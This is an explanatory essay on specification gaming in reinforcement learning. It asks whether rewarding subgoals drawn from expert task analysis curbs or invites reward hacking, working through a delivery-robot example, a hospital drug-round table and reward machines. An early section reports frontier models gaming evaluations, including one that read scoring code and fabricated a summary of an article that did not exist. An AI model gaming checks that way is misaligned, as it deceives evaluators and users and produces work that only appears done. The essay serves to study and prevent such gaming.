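# Does breaking a task into subgoals curb or invite specification gaming?

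## What is specification gaming, and what changes when subgoals are rewarded?

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on a stated objective without doing what its designer intended. A student who copies a classmate's homework, for example, has gamed the instruction to hand in correct answers. The example comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 DeepMind article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, who had by then collected about 60 cases from artificial agents. Many of the cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and is trained with a numerical reward for the results. The designer can reward the final outcome alone, or also reward subgoals on the way there. Human factors, the study of people at work, has methods for drawing a task's subgoals out of experts. Researchers disagree about whether a reward built on those subgoals might leave a system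 less room to game or more.

### States, rewards and proxies

A reinforcement learning problem has a handful of standard parts. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as where a robot stands and what it holds. In each state the system takes an action, the state changes, and a reward arrives, which is a single number and very often zero. The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted:

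G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 40 steps away adds 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, to the return.

Nothing in this formula refers to what the designer wants. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob. Alice has a task in mind and must find a reward that conveys it to Bob, who sees only the reward. In the notation of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), r* is the true objective, which no one observes directly, and r̃ is the proxy, the measurable stand-in used in training. The proxy is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the preference order given by r*. So every value of a proxy can be wrong without doing harm, provided the proxy ranks good behaviour above bad.

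For its experiments, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on the evaluation but that developers or users did not intend. One of its eight settings is a data-entry job in which the file describing one task is empty. According to the prompt, a loose check will look for an answer to every task in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring code, found that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of a nonexistent article. Every frontier model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open-weight models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning gamed 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

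Papers on trained systems often call specification gaming "reward hacking", though some keep that term for exploitation during training, and some formal work reserves it for cases where increasing the proxy reduces the true objective. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark paper on coding agents, summarises a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues as showing that almost every proxy is hackable in this last sense. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the problem to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which is working as it should. They add that a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a worse one would have missed, so a specification that was once good enough may not remain so as algorithms improve.

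### A delivery robot, paid two ways

Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from a depot and carry it through a garden gate to a customer's door. Under an outcome reward, the robot earns 1 only when the parcel's tag comes within a metre of the door, which ends the run. Under a subgoal reward, it earns the same 1, plus 0.1 each time it picks up the parcel and 0.1 each time it carries the parcel through the gate. The tag reading is already a proxy, since the designer wants an intact parcel and the sensor measures distance.

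Suppose that an ordinary delivery reaches the parcel at step 10, the gate at step 25 and the door at step 40. A robot that hurls the parcel over the fence gets it to the door at step 30. Putting the parcel down and picking it up again takes two steps. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, the returns are:

| What the robot does | Outcome reward | Subgoal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never finds the parcel | 0 | 0 |
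| Picks up the parcel, then gets lost | 0 | 0.09 |
| Carries the parcel to the door | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Throws the parcel over the fence | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Picks up the parcel and puts it down, for ever | 0 | 4.54 |

Under the outcome reward, throwing scores higher than carrying because it is quicker and the sensor cannot distinguish a broken parcel from a sound one. The gate bonus puts carrying narrowly ahead, but the pick-up bonus that comes with it makes endless fumbling score higher than five proper deliveries. Giving each bonus only once per run would fix this, and carrying would then score highest in the table, though the table includes only the five behaviours that someone thought to write down.

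### Why designers reward subgoals at all

Getting lost with the parcel in hand scores 0.09 under the subgoal reward and zero under the outcome reward. That small difference is the usual reason for adding subgoals. An outcome reward is typically sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, while a dense reward gives feedback often. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains why sparse rewards make learning hard. All failed runs have the same return, so the system has no information to guide its search until it first reaches the goal by chance. Even then, it still has to work out which of the many actions in that run deserve the credit.

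*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a corridor with n₁ cells between the start and the goal and n₂ cells in the wrong direction. If a learner wanders at random and receives only the final reward, the expected amount of experience it needs is at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1, which is over a million for 20 cells. Adding rewards for good intermediate moves and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar cells reduces this to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2, or 42 for a corridor with 20 cells each way. The bonus alone achieves most of that reduction without subgoals, bringing the figure down to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), or 840 for the same corridor.

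Real tasks have far more states than a corridor, so the help matters more. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, point out that even the best general-purpose exploration has to visit every state at least once in the worst case. In their example, a learner starts in the middle of a maze. An uninformed learner searches both halves, while reward shaping (extra reward along the way, based on what the designer knows) can rule out the half without the goal. They write that a reward in principle need only specify what the task is, but in practice designers add hints about how to do it.

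The spacing of the hints matters because it affects how long learning takes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews 2003 work by Laud and DeJong, who defined the reward horizon as the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. The delivery robot's bonuses cut its longest wait for an informative reward from 40 decisions to 15. When the horizon is short, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the problem rather than the size of the whole problem.

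Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025), in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, tested this in a grid world where agents must block laser beams for one another to reach an exit. Crossing a laser is necessary but earns no reward. Two algorithms designed to discover subgoals on their own did no better there than one of the ordinary algorithms. In a smaller map with two lasers, the agents learned a good policy much faster when the researchers rewarded the team the first time each agent crossed each laser. Delaying that reward by even a few steps made the learned policy worse, although the share of transitions that carried a reward stayed the same.

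Density is usually measured as the share of transitions that are rewarded, but the same paper shows that this measure can mislead. In a small map, 3 of 101 possible transitions led to a reward. When Molinghen and Lenaerts blocked up to four of the unrewarded transitions, the density rose slightly, but random exploration reached the exit less often. Rewards therefore have to be on steps the task requires, and raising their density is not enough.

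The same choice comes up in training language models to solve mathematical problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style treatment, defines an outcome reward as 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up scores for the individual steps of reasoning, so it is a subgoal reward. Outcome feedback is easier to collect, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) asks whether the considerable human effort of labeling each step is fundamentally necessary.

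### Two rival claims

Everything so far concerns speed. The dispute is about what the system ends up doing.

One view is that subgoals curb gaming because they leave less unspecified. An outcome reward doesn't specify what should happen between the start and the finish, which is why the robot can throw parcels and still be rewarded. Ought (2022), a research organisation, contrasts two ways to train an adviser on business decisions. One trains it on returns and other long-term metrics, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. The other trains it on actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly. Ought prefers systems built on task decompositions that people can understand, with direct supervision of each step, and argues that in the long term these help to avoid catastrophes caused by systems gaming outcome measures. *Let's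 Verify Step by Step* (2023), a study of mathematical reasoning, argues similarly that outcomes are an imperfect proxy for the behaviour people want and that supervision by outcome is harder to scrutinise.

Subgoals may also expose a shortcut early, before it has produced a result that looks fine. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, observe that a model optimised only for final answers can reach the right one through wrong reasoning. Wrong answers are easy to filter out, but catching wrong reasoning behind a right answer requires checking the steps.

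The opposing view is that each subgoal is one more proxy, with its own gap between what it measures and what the designer meant. Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed shaping rewards as one cause of specification gaming. Their example is a boat that circles to collect bonuses and never finishes its race. For language models, the worry is about the models that score individual steps. According to *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a way to combine step scores with outcome checks, these models are themselves trained and can be biased or exploitable, while outcome rewards are difficult to hack when the checker is trustworthy.

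This objection also concerns method, because a subgoal encodes the designer's idea of how to do the task, and that idea may be wrong. AlphaGo's Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished human experts and proved pivotal to the game. Rewarding the kind of move experts approve of could well have trained AlphaGo not to play it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, criticize shaping because it tends to introduce human biases about how a task should be done, when the reward should motivate the outcomes people intend.

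Yet Shi and Knox recommend something close to decomposition in the same paper. If an objective has no measurable proxy, they advise breaking it into more concrete sub-objectives that have one. If the proxies are gameable, they advise using a more varied set, so that gaming all of them at once requires behaviour close to the real objective. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because their sub-objectives for a car journey, such as time, cost and collisions, describe different aspects of the result and do not prescribe a route.

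Much of the disagreement seems to come from two assumptions. The first, made by the hopeful camp, is that a system must satisfy the subgoals together. The parcel-fumbling robot could satisfy one subgoal repeatedly because its rewards were simply added up. The second concerns how the outcome is checked, which the two camps tend to imagine differently. If the check is a proof verifier or the rules of chess, subgoals seem to add little protection. They offer much more if the check is a tag sensor, or if the outcome will not be known for twenty years. Ought bases part of its case on tasks like these, including long-range forecasting and policy decisions. Neither outcome rewards nor subgoal rewards are safe by default. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which studies small language models, warns that rewarding only final answers lets models exploit memorised patterns and surface cues, and that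 step rewards can produce needlessly long chains of reasoning unless something constrains the whole.

### Three uses of subgoals

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for three different jobs.

A designer may reward subgoals to speed up learning. Abel and colleagues call such rewards "bread crumbs", as distinct from rewards that define the task. If the gate bonus is a bread crumb, it exists only because the gate lies on the way to the door, and a robot that finds a better legitimate route should take that route. The bonus has failed if it changes which behaviour is best. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recommends first writing a reward that faithfully expresses the task, then adding help for learning in a form that does not alter the intended behaviour. Gupta and colleagues report that practitioners rarely do this and mostly rely on hand-made bonuses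 that may carry a bias.

Designers can also use subgoals to express what they want. If the customer has flowerbeds and really wants the robot to use the gate, the bonus is part of the task and is meant to change which behaviour is best. A bonus that left throwing as the best option would be useless. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that people often care how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does. They also think about long tasks in subtasks, and have views on which to do, in what order and how.

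Finally, subgoals can be used to judge work. An inspector might watch a recording of the delivery and mark each stage, with no effect on the robot's training. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem and used a scoring model to help choose among them. The scorer needs to detect bad steps, including those that lead to a good result. They also trained models against such scores, which makes bad steps harder to detect because the model being trained adapts to the scorer.

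A guarantee that suits one of these uses can be irrelevant to another. A proof that a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged is what a designer wants from a bread crumb, but it doesn't help the customer with the flowerbeds. Whether subgoals curb or invite gaming may therefore depend on the use.

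## How do human factors specialists get the structure of a task from experts?

The delivery robot's bonuses came from a designer's guess about what matters on the way to a customer's door. Human factors specialists try to replace such guesses with evidence from the people who do the work. Their best-known method is hierarchical task analysis, which the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan set out in 1967. Its early users wanted to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. Time-and-motion study, which records the movements in a repetitive job, helped little because so much of the operators' work was mental. Stanton (2006), in *Hierarchical task analysis*, reports that the method had been in continuous use for more than 30 years, for purposes its pioneers could not have foreseen, including designing interfaces and predicting errors.

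### Goals, plans and a stopping rule

The analyst starts with a goal. According to *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003), a list of actions alone can mislead because people doing complex work reach the same goal in different ways. The goal should be a state of affairs that someone could check. Annett advises analysts to ask everyone with a stake in the task, such as managers, trainers and operators, what objective evidence would show success and what would follow from failure. If they can't answer, Annett concludes that they are unclear about the system's purpose. That conclusion is harsh on experts who can recognize good work but can't describe what makes it good.

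Next the analyst splits the goal. It may consist of several conditions on the result, such as arriving at a destination with little effort and no injury. Shi and Knox's sub-objectives for a car journey are conditions of this kind. The goal may also have subgoals along the route, such as the delivery robot's gate. Hierarchical task analysis allows both, so using it does not commit a designer to rewarding one particular way of doing the job.

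Each subgoal defines what Annett calls an operation. An operation has an input (the circumstances that make the goal active), an action, and feedback that shows whether the person has reached the goal. When someone hammers a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a blow, and the feedback is the sight of a flush nail. Annett complains that analysts neglect feedback because they write "do x" when they should write "achieve state x". Feedback matters most to a reward designer, since the reward has to measure it. The operations under a goal should not overlap, and together they should cover everything the goal requires.

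To describe a task, the analyst must write a plan as well as a set of subgoals. The plan specifies when to pursue each subgoal, in what order, and when to stop. Writing it is a separate step in the *Hierarchical Task Analysis flowchart* of Stanton, Salmon and Rafferty (2013). In *New graphical and text-based notations for representing task decomposition hierarchies*, Huddlestone and Stanton (2016) treat both the subgoals and the conditions for starting, ordering and leaving them as central to the method.

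The simplest plan is a fixed sequence. Others contain a choice (if x, do this; if y, do that) or require a person to pursue two goals at once. In Annett's example, a warship's crew must keep scanning for submarines while they classify the contacts they already have. The plan also determines which goals are active. A supermarket cashier's goal of keeping the conveyor clean stays latent until something spills. Plans can also include repetition, as when the cashier prices items until none are left and then works out the total.

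The delivery robot that endlessly dropped and picked up its parcel had subgoals but no plan for when to pursue them. An analyst would have had to write down a rule such as "pick up the parcel once, and again only after dropping it by accident".

An analyst could also keep splitting a task forever. Annett and Duncan proposed stopping when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, p × c, is acceptably low. Suppose that nurses write down the wrong time for one dose in 100, at a cost of 1 unit, and misidentify one patient in 1,000, at a cost of 500. The products are 0.01 and 0.5. If the hospital tolerates a product of up to 0.1, the analyst can leave "record the time" as it is but must split "confirm who the patient is" into smaller steps. In practice, analysts often have to estimate both the probability and the cost.

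The right level of detail also depends on who will do the task. Annett points out that a training course for complete novices needs much more detail than a study of how new equipment would affect experienced operators. The p in the rule is normally the chance that someone trying to do the job will slip. But a system trained on a reward may produce the right feedback in a way no nurse would think of, so a step that an analyst can safely leave whole for a person may need splitting for a machine.

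People find the procedure difficult, even though it looks mechanical. Annett reports that in an experiment, students who had learned the main features of the method did poorly when they analysed how to paint a door or make a cup of tea, especially at building the hierarchy. Better training helped a second group but did not remove the problems. A survey of practitioners' work found a stopping rule in only half of the studies. Annett regards an empirical test of the analyst's conclusions as the ultimate check, but says such results are "rarely, if ever, reported". A hierarchy can therefore look orderly and have little evidence behind it, so a designer who uses one for a reward should ask how the analyst checked it.

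### A drug at the bedside

In *Applying hierarchical task analysis to medication administration errors*, Lane, Stanton and Harrison (2006) predicted where mistakes are likely when staff give a patient a drug. Lane, who had trained as a hospital pharmacy technician, drew up the task analysis. Two nurses, a hospital risk manager and two patient safety experts reviewed it. The analysis assumes that someone has already written the order and that the ward has the drug.

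The four main subgoals in the table below, and the steps under the first, follow Lane. The other steps and the wording of the plans are illustrative, not a clinical protocol.

| No. | Subgoal | Plan for the steps beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give the prescribed drug to the patient | Do 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order |
| 1 | Check the patient's chart | Do 1.1, then 1.2 |
| 1.1 | Find the chart | Try 1.1.1 to 1.1.5 in turn; stop on finding it |
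| 1.1.1–1.1.5 | Look around the bed, then in four other places | |
| 1.2 | Read the chart | Do 1.2.1 to 1.2.6 |
| 1.2.1–1.2.6 | Read the drug's name, dose, form, strength, route and start date | |
| 2 | Acquire the drug | Do 2.1, then 2.2. If label and chart differ, return the pack and repeat from 2.1. If they match, do 2.3 |
| 2.1 | Take a pack from the ward's stock | |
| 2.2 | Compare the label with the chart | |
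| 2.3 | Measure out the dose | |
| 3 | Administer the drug | Do 3.1. If it confirms the patient's identity, do 3.2 and 3.3 together. If not, withhold the drug and go to 4 |
| 3.1 | Confirm who the patient is | Do 3.1.1, 3.1.2 and 3.1.3. If everything agrees, stop. If anything disagrees, do 3.1.4 |
| 3.1.1 | Ask for the patient's full name and date of birth | |
| 3.1.2 | Compare the answer with the wristband | |
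| 3.1.3 | Compare the wristband with the chart | |
| 3.1.4 | Resolve the mismatch | Do 3.1.4.1, then 3.1.4.2. If the wristband is wrong, do 3.1.4.3 and repeat 3.1. If the chart is wrong, do 3.1.4.4 and start again from 1. If the doubt remains, leave the identity unconfirmed |
| 3.1.4.1 | Set the drug aside | |
| 3.1.4.2 | Find out which record is wrong | |
| 3.1.4.3 | Replace the wristband | |
| 3.1.4.4 | Discard the dose | |
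| 3.2 | Give the drug by the prescribed route | |
| 3.3 | Watch for a reaction | |
| 4 | Record what happened | If the patient received the drug, do 4.1. If not, do 4.2 |
| 4.1 | Record the dose and the time | |
| 4.2 | Record the reason for withholding the drug | |

On most rounds the wristband and the chart agree, and subgoal 3.1.4 stays latent. When they disagree, what the nurse does next depends on which is wrong. The nurse can replace a faulty wristband and carry on with the same dose. But if the nurse has picked up another patient's chart, the dose came from that chart too. A nurse who then found the right chart and gave the dose already in hand would complete every step that looks relevant and still give the patient the wrong drug. Only the plan's instruction to go back to 1 prevents this.

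A set of checks can also fail even when each check succeeds. *Re-examining the requirements for verification of patient identifiers during medication administration* (Jo, Marquard and colleagues, 2013) considers four sources of identity: the patient's own words, the wristband, the order and the label on the drug. A nurse might match the patient's words to the wristband, and the label to the order. Both comparisons could succeed even if the wristband belongs to one patient and the order to another, because the nurse hasn't compared either item in the first pair with either item in the second.

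Jo and colleagues therefore require a chain of matches, each on at least two identifiers, that links every record to something the nurse already trusts. They count the patient's own words as trusted, though they acknowledge that a confused patient may give the wrong details. Four sources allow six possible comparisons, and three can be enough. Of the 20 ways to choose three comparisons, four compare only three of the sources with each other and leave out the fourth. The other 16 all work, in any order. The table uses one of these 16, provided that the label carries the patient's name and date of birth. A score for each successful comparison could not distinguish the 16 sets that work from the four that don't, because the difference lies in how the comparisons connect the sources.

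### Interviews about judgement

A new nurse could follow the whole table and fail to notice that the patient looks worse than an hour ago. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied this kind of noticing in neonatal intensive care. One danger there is a bowel infection that kills 20% to 40% of the infants who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. The nurse has to notice cues that mean little alone but suggest trouble together. Such cues are hard to place in a numbered list because they belong to no particular step.

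Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, argue more generally that a list of component skills can't explain expertise, just as adding up grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation rules can't explain fluency in a language. They add that expertise often shows only in unusual cases. Most cases a doctor sees are routine, and any competent doctor can handle them. Specialists are needed for the rare cases, where they use cues that the usual task description leaves out.

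Even experts may not know which cues they use. Annett recalls skilled operators who could not say how they reached an important decision. An experiment that blocked one source of information after another showed that they were relying on the sound of the machinery rather than, as one would expect, the sight of the product.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for drawing out these cues and judgements. One of the best known is the critical decision method, an interview about a past incident. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents the method as an extension of a 1950s technique for studying critical incidents, and as suited to work done under time pressure and in changing conditions. Klein and MacGregor describe its use with commanders at city fires and wildfires.

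The interviewer goes through the same incident four times, in sessions that usually last at least an hour and a half. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020) calls these passes sweeps. For example, the interviewer might ask a nurse to recall a time when the nurse decided to withhold a drug that the chart called for. In the first sweep, the nurse tells the story from beginning to end. In the second, they build a timeline and mark the points where the nurse made a decision or came to see the situation differently. In the third, the interviewer asks in detail what the nurse noticed and was trying to achieve at each of those points. In the fourth, the interviewer asks what difference it would have made if the facts had changed, such as if the doctor had been out of reach or the patient had been asleep.

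The table contains a rule for withholding a drug when the identity check fails. An interview like this could uncover reasons for withholding it that no rule covers, such as a change in the patient's breathing. It can also reveal the options the nurse considered and rejected, which a record of the nurse's actions would not show.

The main weakness is the reliance on experts' memory. In *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction*, Wingren, Andersson and colleagues (2025) warn that people cannot easily articulate much of their skill, and that they may make up some of their explanations afterwards. The critical decision method also favours unusual incidents by design, so a designer who relied on it alone would learn very little about routine work on the ward.

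Applied cognitive task analysis, a toolkit from 1998, is a lighter alternative with three interviews. In the task diagram interview, which takes 30 to 60 minutes, the expert breaks the job into three to six steps and says which of them demand difficult thinking. The analyst can then spend the remaining time on the steps that need the most judgement. A hierarchical task analysis doesn't make these steps stand out, because it gives "read the chart" and "confirm who the patient is" the same kind of box.

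In the knowledge audit, the analyst takes those difficult steps and asks the expert for examples of known forms of expertise. The analyst asks whether the expert has ever spotted something a novice would have missed, whether the standard procedure has ever seemed likely to fail and what the expert did, and whether the equipment has ever been misleading. For each example, the analyst records why a novice would struggle and which cues and strategies the expert used. A nurse might describe a monitor that shows a normal reading because a sensor has slipped. The analyst would then add to the step "read the monitor" an explanation of when the reading can't be trusted.

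In the simulation interview, the analyst presents a scenario piece by piece. After each piece, the expert says what is going on, what to do, which information led to that view, what else it could mean, and what mistake an inexperienced colleague might make. Dominguez and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three or four experts. Because they all respond to the same events, the analyst can see where they disagree. That comparison is harder with the critical decision method, since each expert recounts a different incident.

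The table of the bedside task also leaves out interruptions. Sitterding, Ebright and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness and Interruption Handling During Medication Administration*, drew on cognitive task analysis to study 230 interruptions. Their themes included what the nurses noticed and what they were uncertain about. Adding "if someone interrupts" to every plan in the table would hardly describe how a nurse decides whether an interruption matters more than giving the drug.

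These interviews produce cues, doubts and reasons, and somebody still has to decide how a machine would detect them before they can be used as subgoals for scoring. For example, "notices that the patient is getting worse" describes good nursing better than "reads the monitor", but it is much harder to measure.

### Constraints instead of steps

A more radical response is to describe the constraints on the work instead of its steps. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run complex plants, and Kim Vicente, a Canadian engineer who built on that work, developed cognitive work analysis to do this. It describes what the work is for, what the equipment can do, and which limits nobody may cross. Workers choose their own method within those constraints. On the ward, two constraints would be that no drug reaches a patient whose identity is in doubt and that the record matches what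 the patient received. The nurse could choose to look at the wristband before or after fetching the drug.

Vicente compares steps to directions and constraints to a map. Directions are easier to follow, but a map lets the driver find another way when a road is closed. The argument for constraints is strongest where the work is unpredictable. An analyst can write steps only for situations that somebody has foreseen. Dangerous situations are often unforeseen, and a worker who knows only the steps has no guidance in them.

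Nursing seems to fit this description better than the bedside table suggests. In *Untenable expectations*, Hawkins and Morse (2022) reanalysed 92 hours of observation and 37 interviews about drug errors in hospitals. They describe nurses' work as cyclical, chaotic and complex, and reject earlier accounts that describe it as linear. The nurses kept changing their priorities and renegotiating their routines.

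Defenders of hierarchical task analysis can reply that this criticism applies to a list of actions, which is not what they produce. Annett starts from goals because the route varies with the circumstances, and a plan can be conditional. An analyst can also stop at a functional description, which states what an operation must achieve and leaves the means open. This comes close to stating a constraint. But Wingren and colleagues, who like the method, found that plans become cumbersome and cluttered when several people act in parallel and each depends on what the others have done.

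Leaving the method open also has a drawback, since people may fail to meet the requirement. The study of identity checks gives some idea of how often. Jo and colleagues' requirement is a constraint in Vicente's sense because it specifies which records the matches must connect but lets the nurse choose among the 16 ways to meet it. They tested it on recordings of emergency nurses who wore eye trackers while giving drugs to students playing patients. The nurses did not know that the researchers were studying identity checks. The nurses met the requirement in 1 of 44 trials (2%) when they checked by hand and in 3 of 25 (12%) when they used a barcode scanner, a difference that could be due to chance.

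Those figures assume that the nurse must verify the wristband and that someone really comparing two items glances elsewhere at most once between them. If one trusts the wristband and allows any number of glances in between, the rates rise to 25% and 64%, but most of the hand checks still fell short. Jo and colleagues suggest that the requirement may be hard to remember because there are so many acceptable ways to meet it. They propose, among other remedies, teaching nurses to pick a single trusted source and compare everything else with it, which amounts to a fixed method. They did not test that remedy, and their nurses all came from one hospital, so the result is weak evidence at most.

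It also shows the risk of copying what experts do. An analyst who wrote down these nurses' habits would have left most of the safety check out of the task description. This is one reason Annett wants analysts to ask what should happen and what might happen, and to compare several sources, including manuals and accident data.

The choice between steps and constraints probably depends on how much of the work an analyst can foresee. Pricing groceries is a good candidate for steps, but an emergency in a power station is not. Constraints also leave room for a better method that no expert has thought of, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, but they permit whatever the analyst forgets to forbid. This rarely matters on a hospital ward, because a nurse who reads "no drug without a confirmed identity" also knows not to wake a sleeping patient at 3 a.m. to confirm a vitamin pill.

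### From people to robots

Robots lack that background. In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (2024), Leahy and Siu observe that most people would move quietly on seeing a sleeping baby, without being asked. Someone has to make that expectation explicit for a robot. Leahy and Siu propose robot task analysis, which adapts applied cognitive task analysis to the design of autonomous systems.

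Leahy and Siu keep the three interviews but change what the interviewer looks for. The task diagram should also cover the physical and sensory side of each step, which people take for granted when they instruct one another. The knowledge audit should show engineers what information the task requires before they choose sensors and algorithms. For the simulation interview, Leahy and Siu expect that engineers will also have to shadow the expert at work, because experts describe less of what they do as it becomes automatic.

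Their main addition is a matrix that lists usually unspoken human expectations along one side and parts of the robot, such as its motion planner or the way it communicates, along the other. For each pair, the designers ask whether the two conflict. Leahy and Siu started the list with 15 common expectations, many of them from research on infants, where psychologists learn what people expect by seeing what surprises a baby. For instance, people expect others to move smoothly and efficiently towards their goals and to look at whatever they are about to deal with.

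People expect robots to move smoothly, but one common type of motion planner produces jagged paths. The matrix is supposed to help designers notice this conflict during design, before a customer finds the robot unnerving. In other cases, designers may decide to violate an expectation and warn people instead. For example, a robot that searches a room in a statistically efficient pattern can look as if it is wandering, and Leahy and Siu would keep the pattern and explain it to users.

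One of the 15 expectations is the legal maxim that everything not forbidden is allowed. Among people, the other 14 limit it. A system trained only to raise its reward behaves as if this maxim were the only expectation, which makes a list of the other 14 look useful well beyond robots. Leahy and Siu believe that the matrix would reduce the number of design cycles, but they support this with only an argument and a fragment of a self-driving car design, and leave validation to future work.

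Wingren and colleagues used hierarchical task analysis to program a robot that advises pharmacy customers about emergency contraceptive pills. They recorded two pharmacists in a laboratory, each serving three people who played customers, and built the analysis from the recordings. A pharmacist on the team helped refine it. They then turned its subgoals into states of the robot's program. For example, the robot enters a state called "Greet", says hello, and moves on to a state called "IdentifyNeed". The analysis also helped them identify when a human pharmacist should take over.

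This is a control program, not a reward. The difference matters because a program keeps the plan, as the rules for moving from one state to the next. A reward contains no such rules unless the designer builds them in, and a task analysis does not specify how many points each subgoal should earn. Choosing those points can be awkward, as with subgoal 3.1.4 in the bedside table, resolving a mismatch. If a nursing robot earned a bonus for this subgoal, it would score higher on days when wristbands and charts disagreed, and would have a reason to cause such mismatches. If the subgoal earned nothing, a robot that ignored a mismatch would lose no points before the wrong patient swallowed the drug, and might lose none afterward.

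## Does a reward built on subgoals express intent better than one built on outcomes?

A designer can build a reward from two parts of a task analysis, the subgoals and the plan that links them. The plan contains some of the intent, such as the bedside rule that a nurse who has used the wrong chart must start over. A reward for the final result leaves this out. A reward built on subgoals can include it, but only if the designer encodes the plan too, and designers often encode very little of it.

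### How much of the plan gets through

The simplest way to turn subgoals into a reward is to give a bonus every time the system reaches one, as the delivery robot's reward did. This keeps the list of subgoals but drops their order, their conditions and the stopping rule. Because the reward depends only on the current state and action, the robot gets the same bonus for its fiftieth pick-up as for its first.

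A reward machine captures more of the designer's intent than a reward based only on the outcome. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as an automaton with a finite number of states that runs alongside the task. At each step, a labelling function lists which events from a fixed set have just occurred, such as "the robot picked up the parcel". Those events and the machine's current state determine its next state and the reward. In the paper's main example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the agent reaches the coffee, then moves to a second state, where it gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the run without a reward, so the agent has to avoid the decorations as well as complete the subgoals in sequence.

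The machine state is, in the words of *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), a "memory of which subgoals have been completed". The learner has to see it, because the same action in the same place can now earn different rewards. A machine for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel yet | The robot picks up the parcel | Collected | 0.1 |
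| Collected | The robot carries the parcel through the gate | Past the gate | 0.1 |
| Past the gate | The tag comes within a metre of the door | End | 1 |
| No parcel yet, or collected | The tag comes within a metre of the door | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and earns nothing. Endless fumbling now returns 0.09 instead of 4.54, because a pick-up earns a reward only in the first state. Throwing the parcel over the fence also returns 0.09, while an ordinary delivery still returns 0.84. But the robot could carry the parcel through the gate at step 25 and throw it the rest of the way. If the parcel landed at step 30, the return would be 0.91, more than for an ordinary delivery. The machine enforces the order of events, but it doesn't help the sensors recognise a proper delivery.

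The labelling function is a weak point because the machine cannot distinguish between situations that have the same labels. In the definition in *RM-VLM* (2026), there are far fewer possible combinations of labels than states of the environment, which keeps the machine small but means that some different states have the same labels. If no label describes a broken parcel, the machine cannot penalise one, however its states are arranged.

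Toro Icarte and colleagues show that reward machines can represent sequences, loops and conditions, which covers most of what an analyst writes in a plan. But reward machines can't count without limit. If a customer may bring any number of items, a reward machine can check that the cashier keeps pricing items until none are left, but not that the cashier priced exactly as many as the customer unloaded. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) add richer kinds of memory for tasks like this.

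The bedside identity checks don't need that extension. A machine with one state for each combination of comparisons already made can separate the combinations that work from those that don't, and six possible comparisons require only 64 states.

A designer can also use a reward machine without rewarding subgoals. In *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2019) turn a plan into a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 when the agent completes the whole plan and nothing before that. The agent then has no bonus to collect repeatedly, but the reward is as sparse as an outcome reward. To speed up learning, they use the subgoals to guide the search, letting the agent choose only subtasks that advance the plan.

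Writing a plan into the reward does harm when the plan is stricter than the designer's intent. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that has to build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron in a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass in a toolshed. A reward machine built from the iron-bridge plan gives no reward for a rope bridge, even if the grass is close by and the iron is far away.

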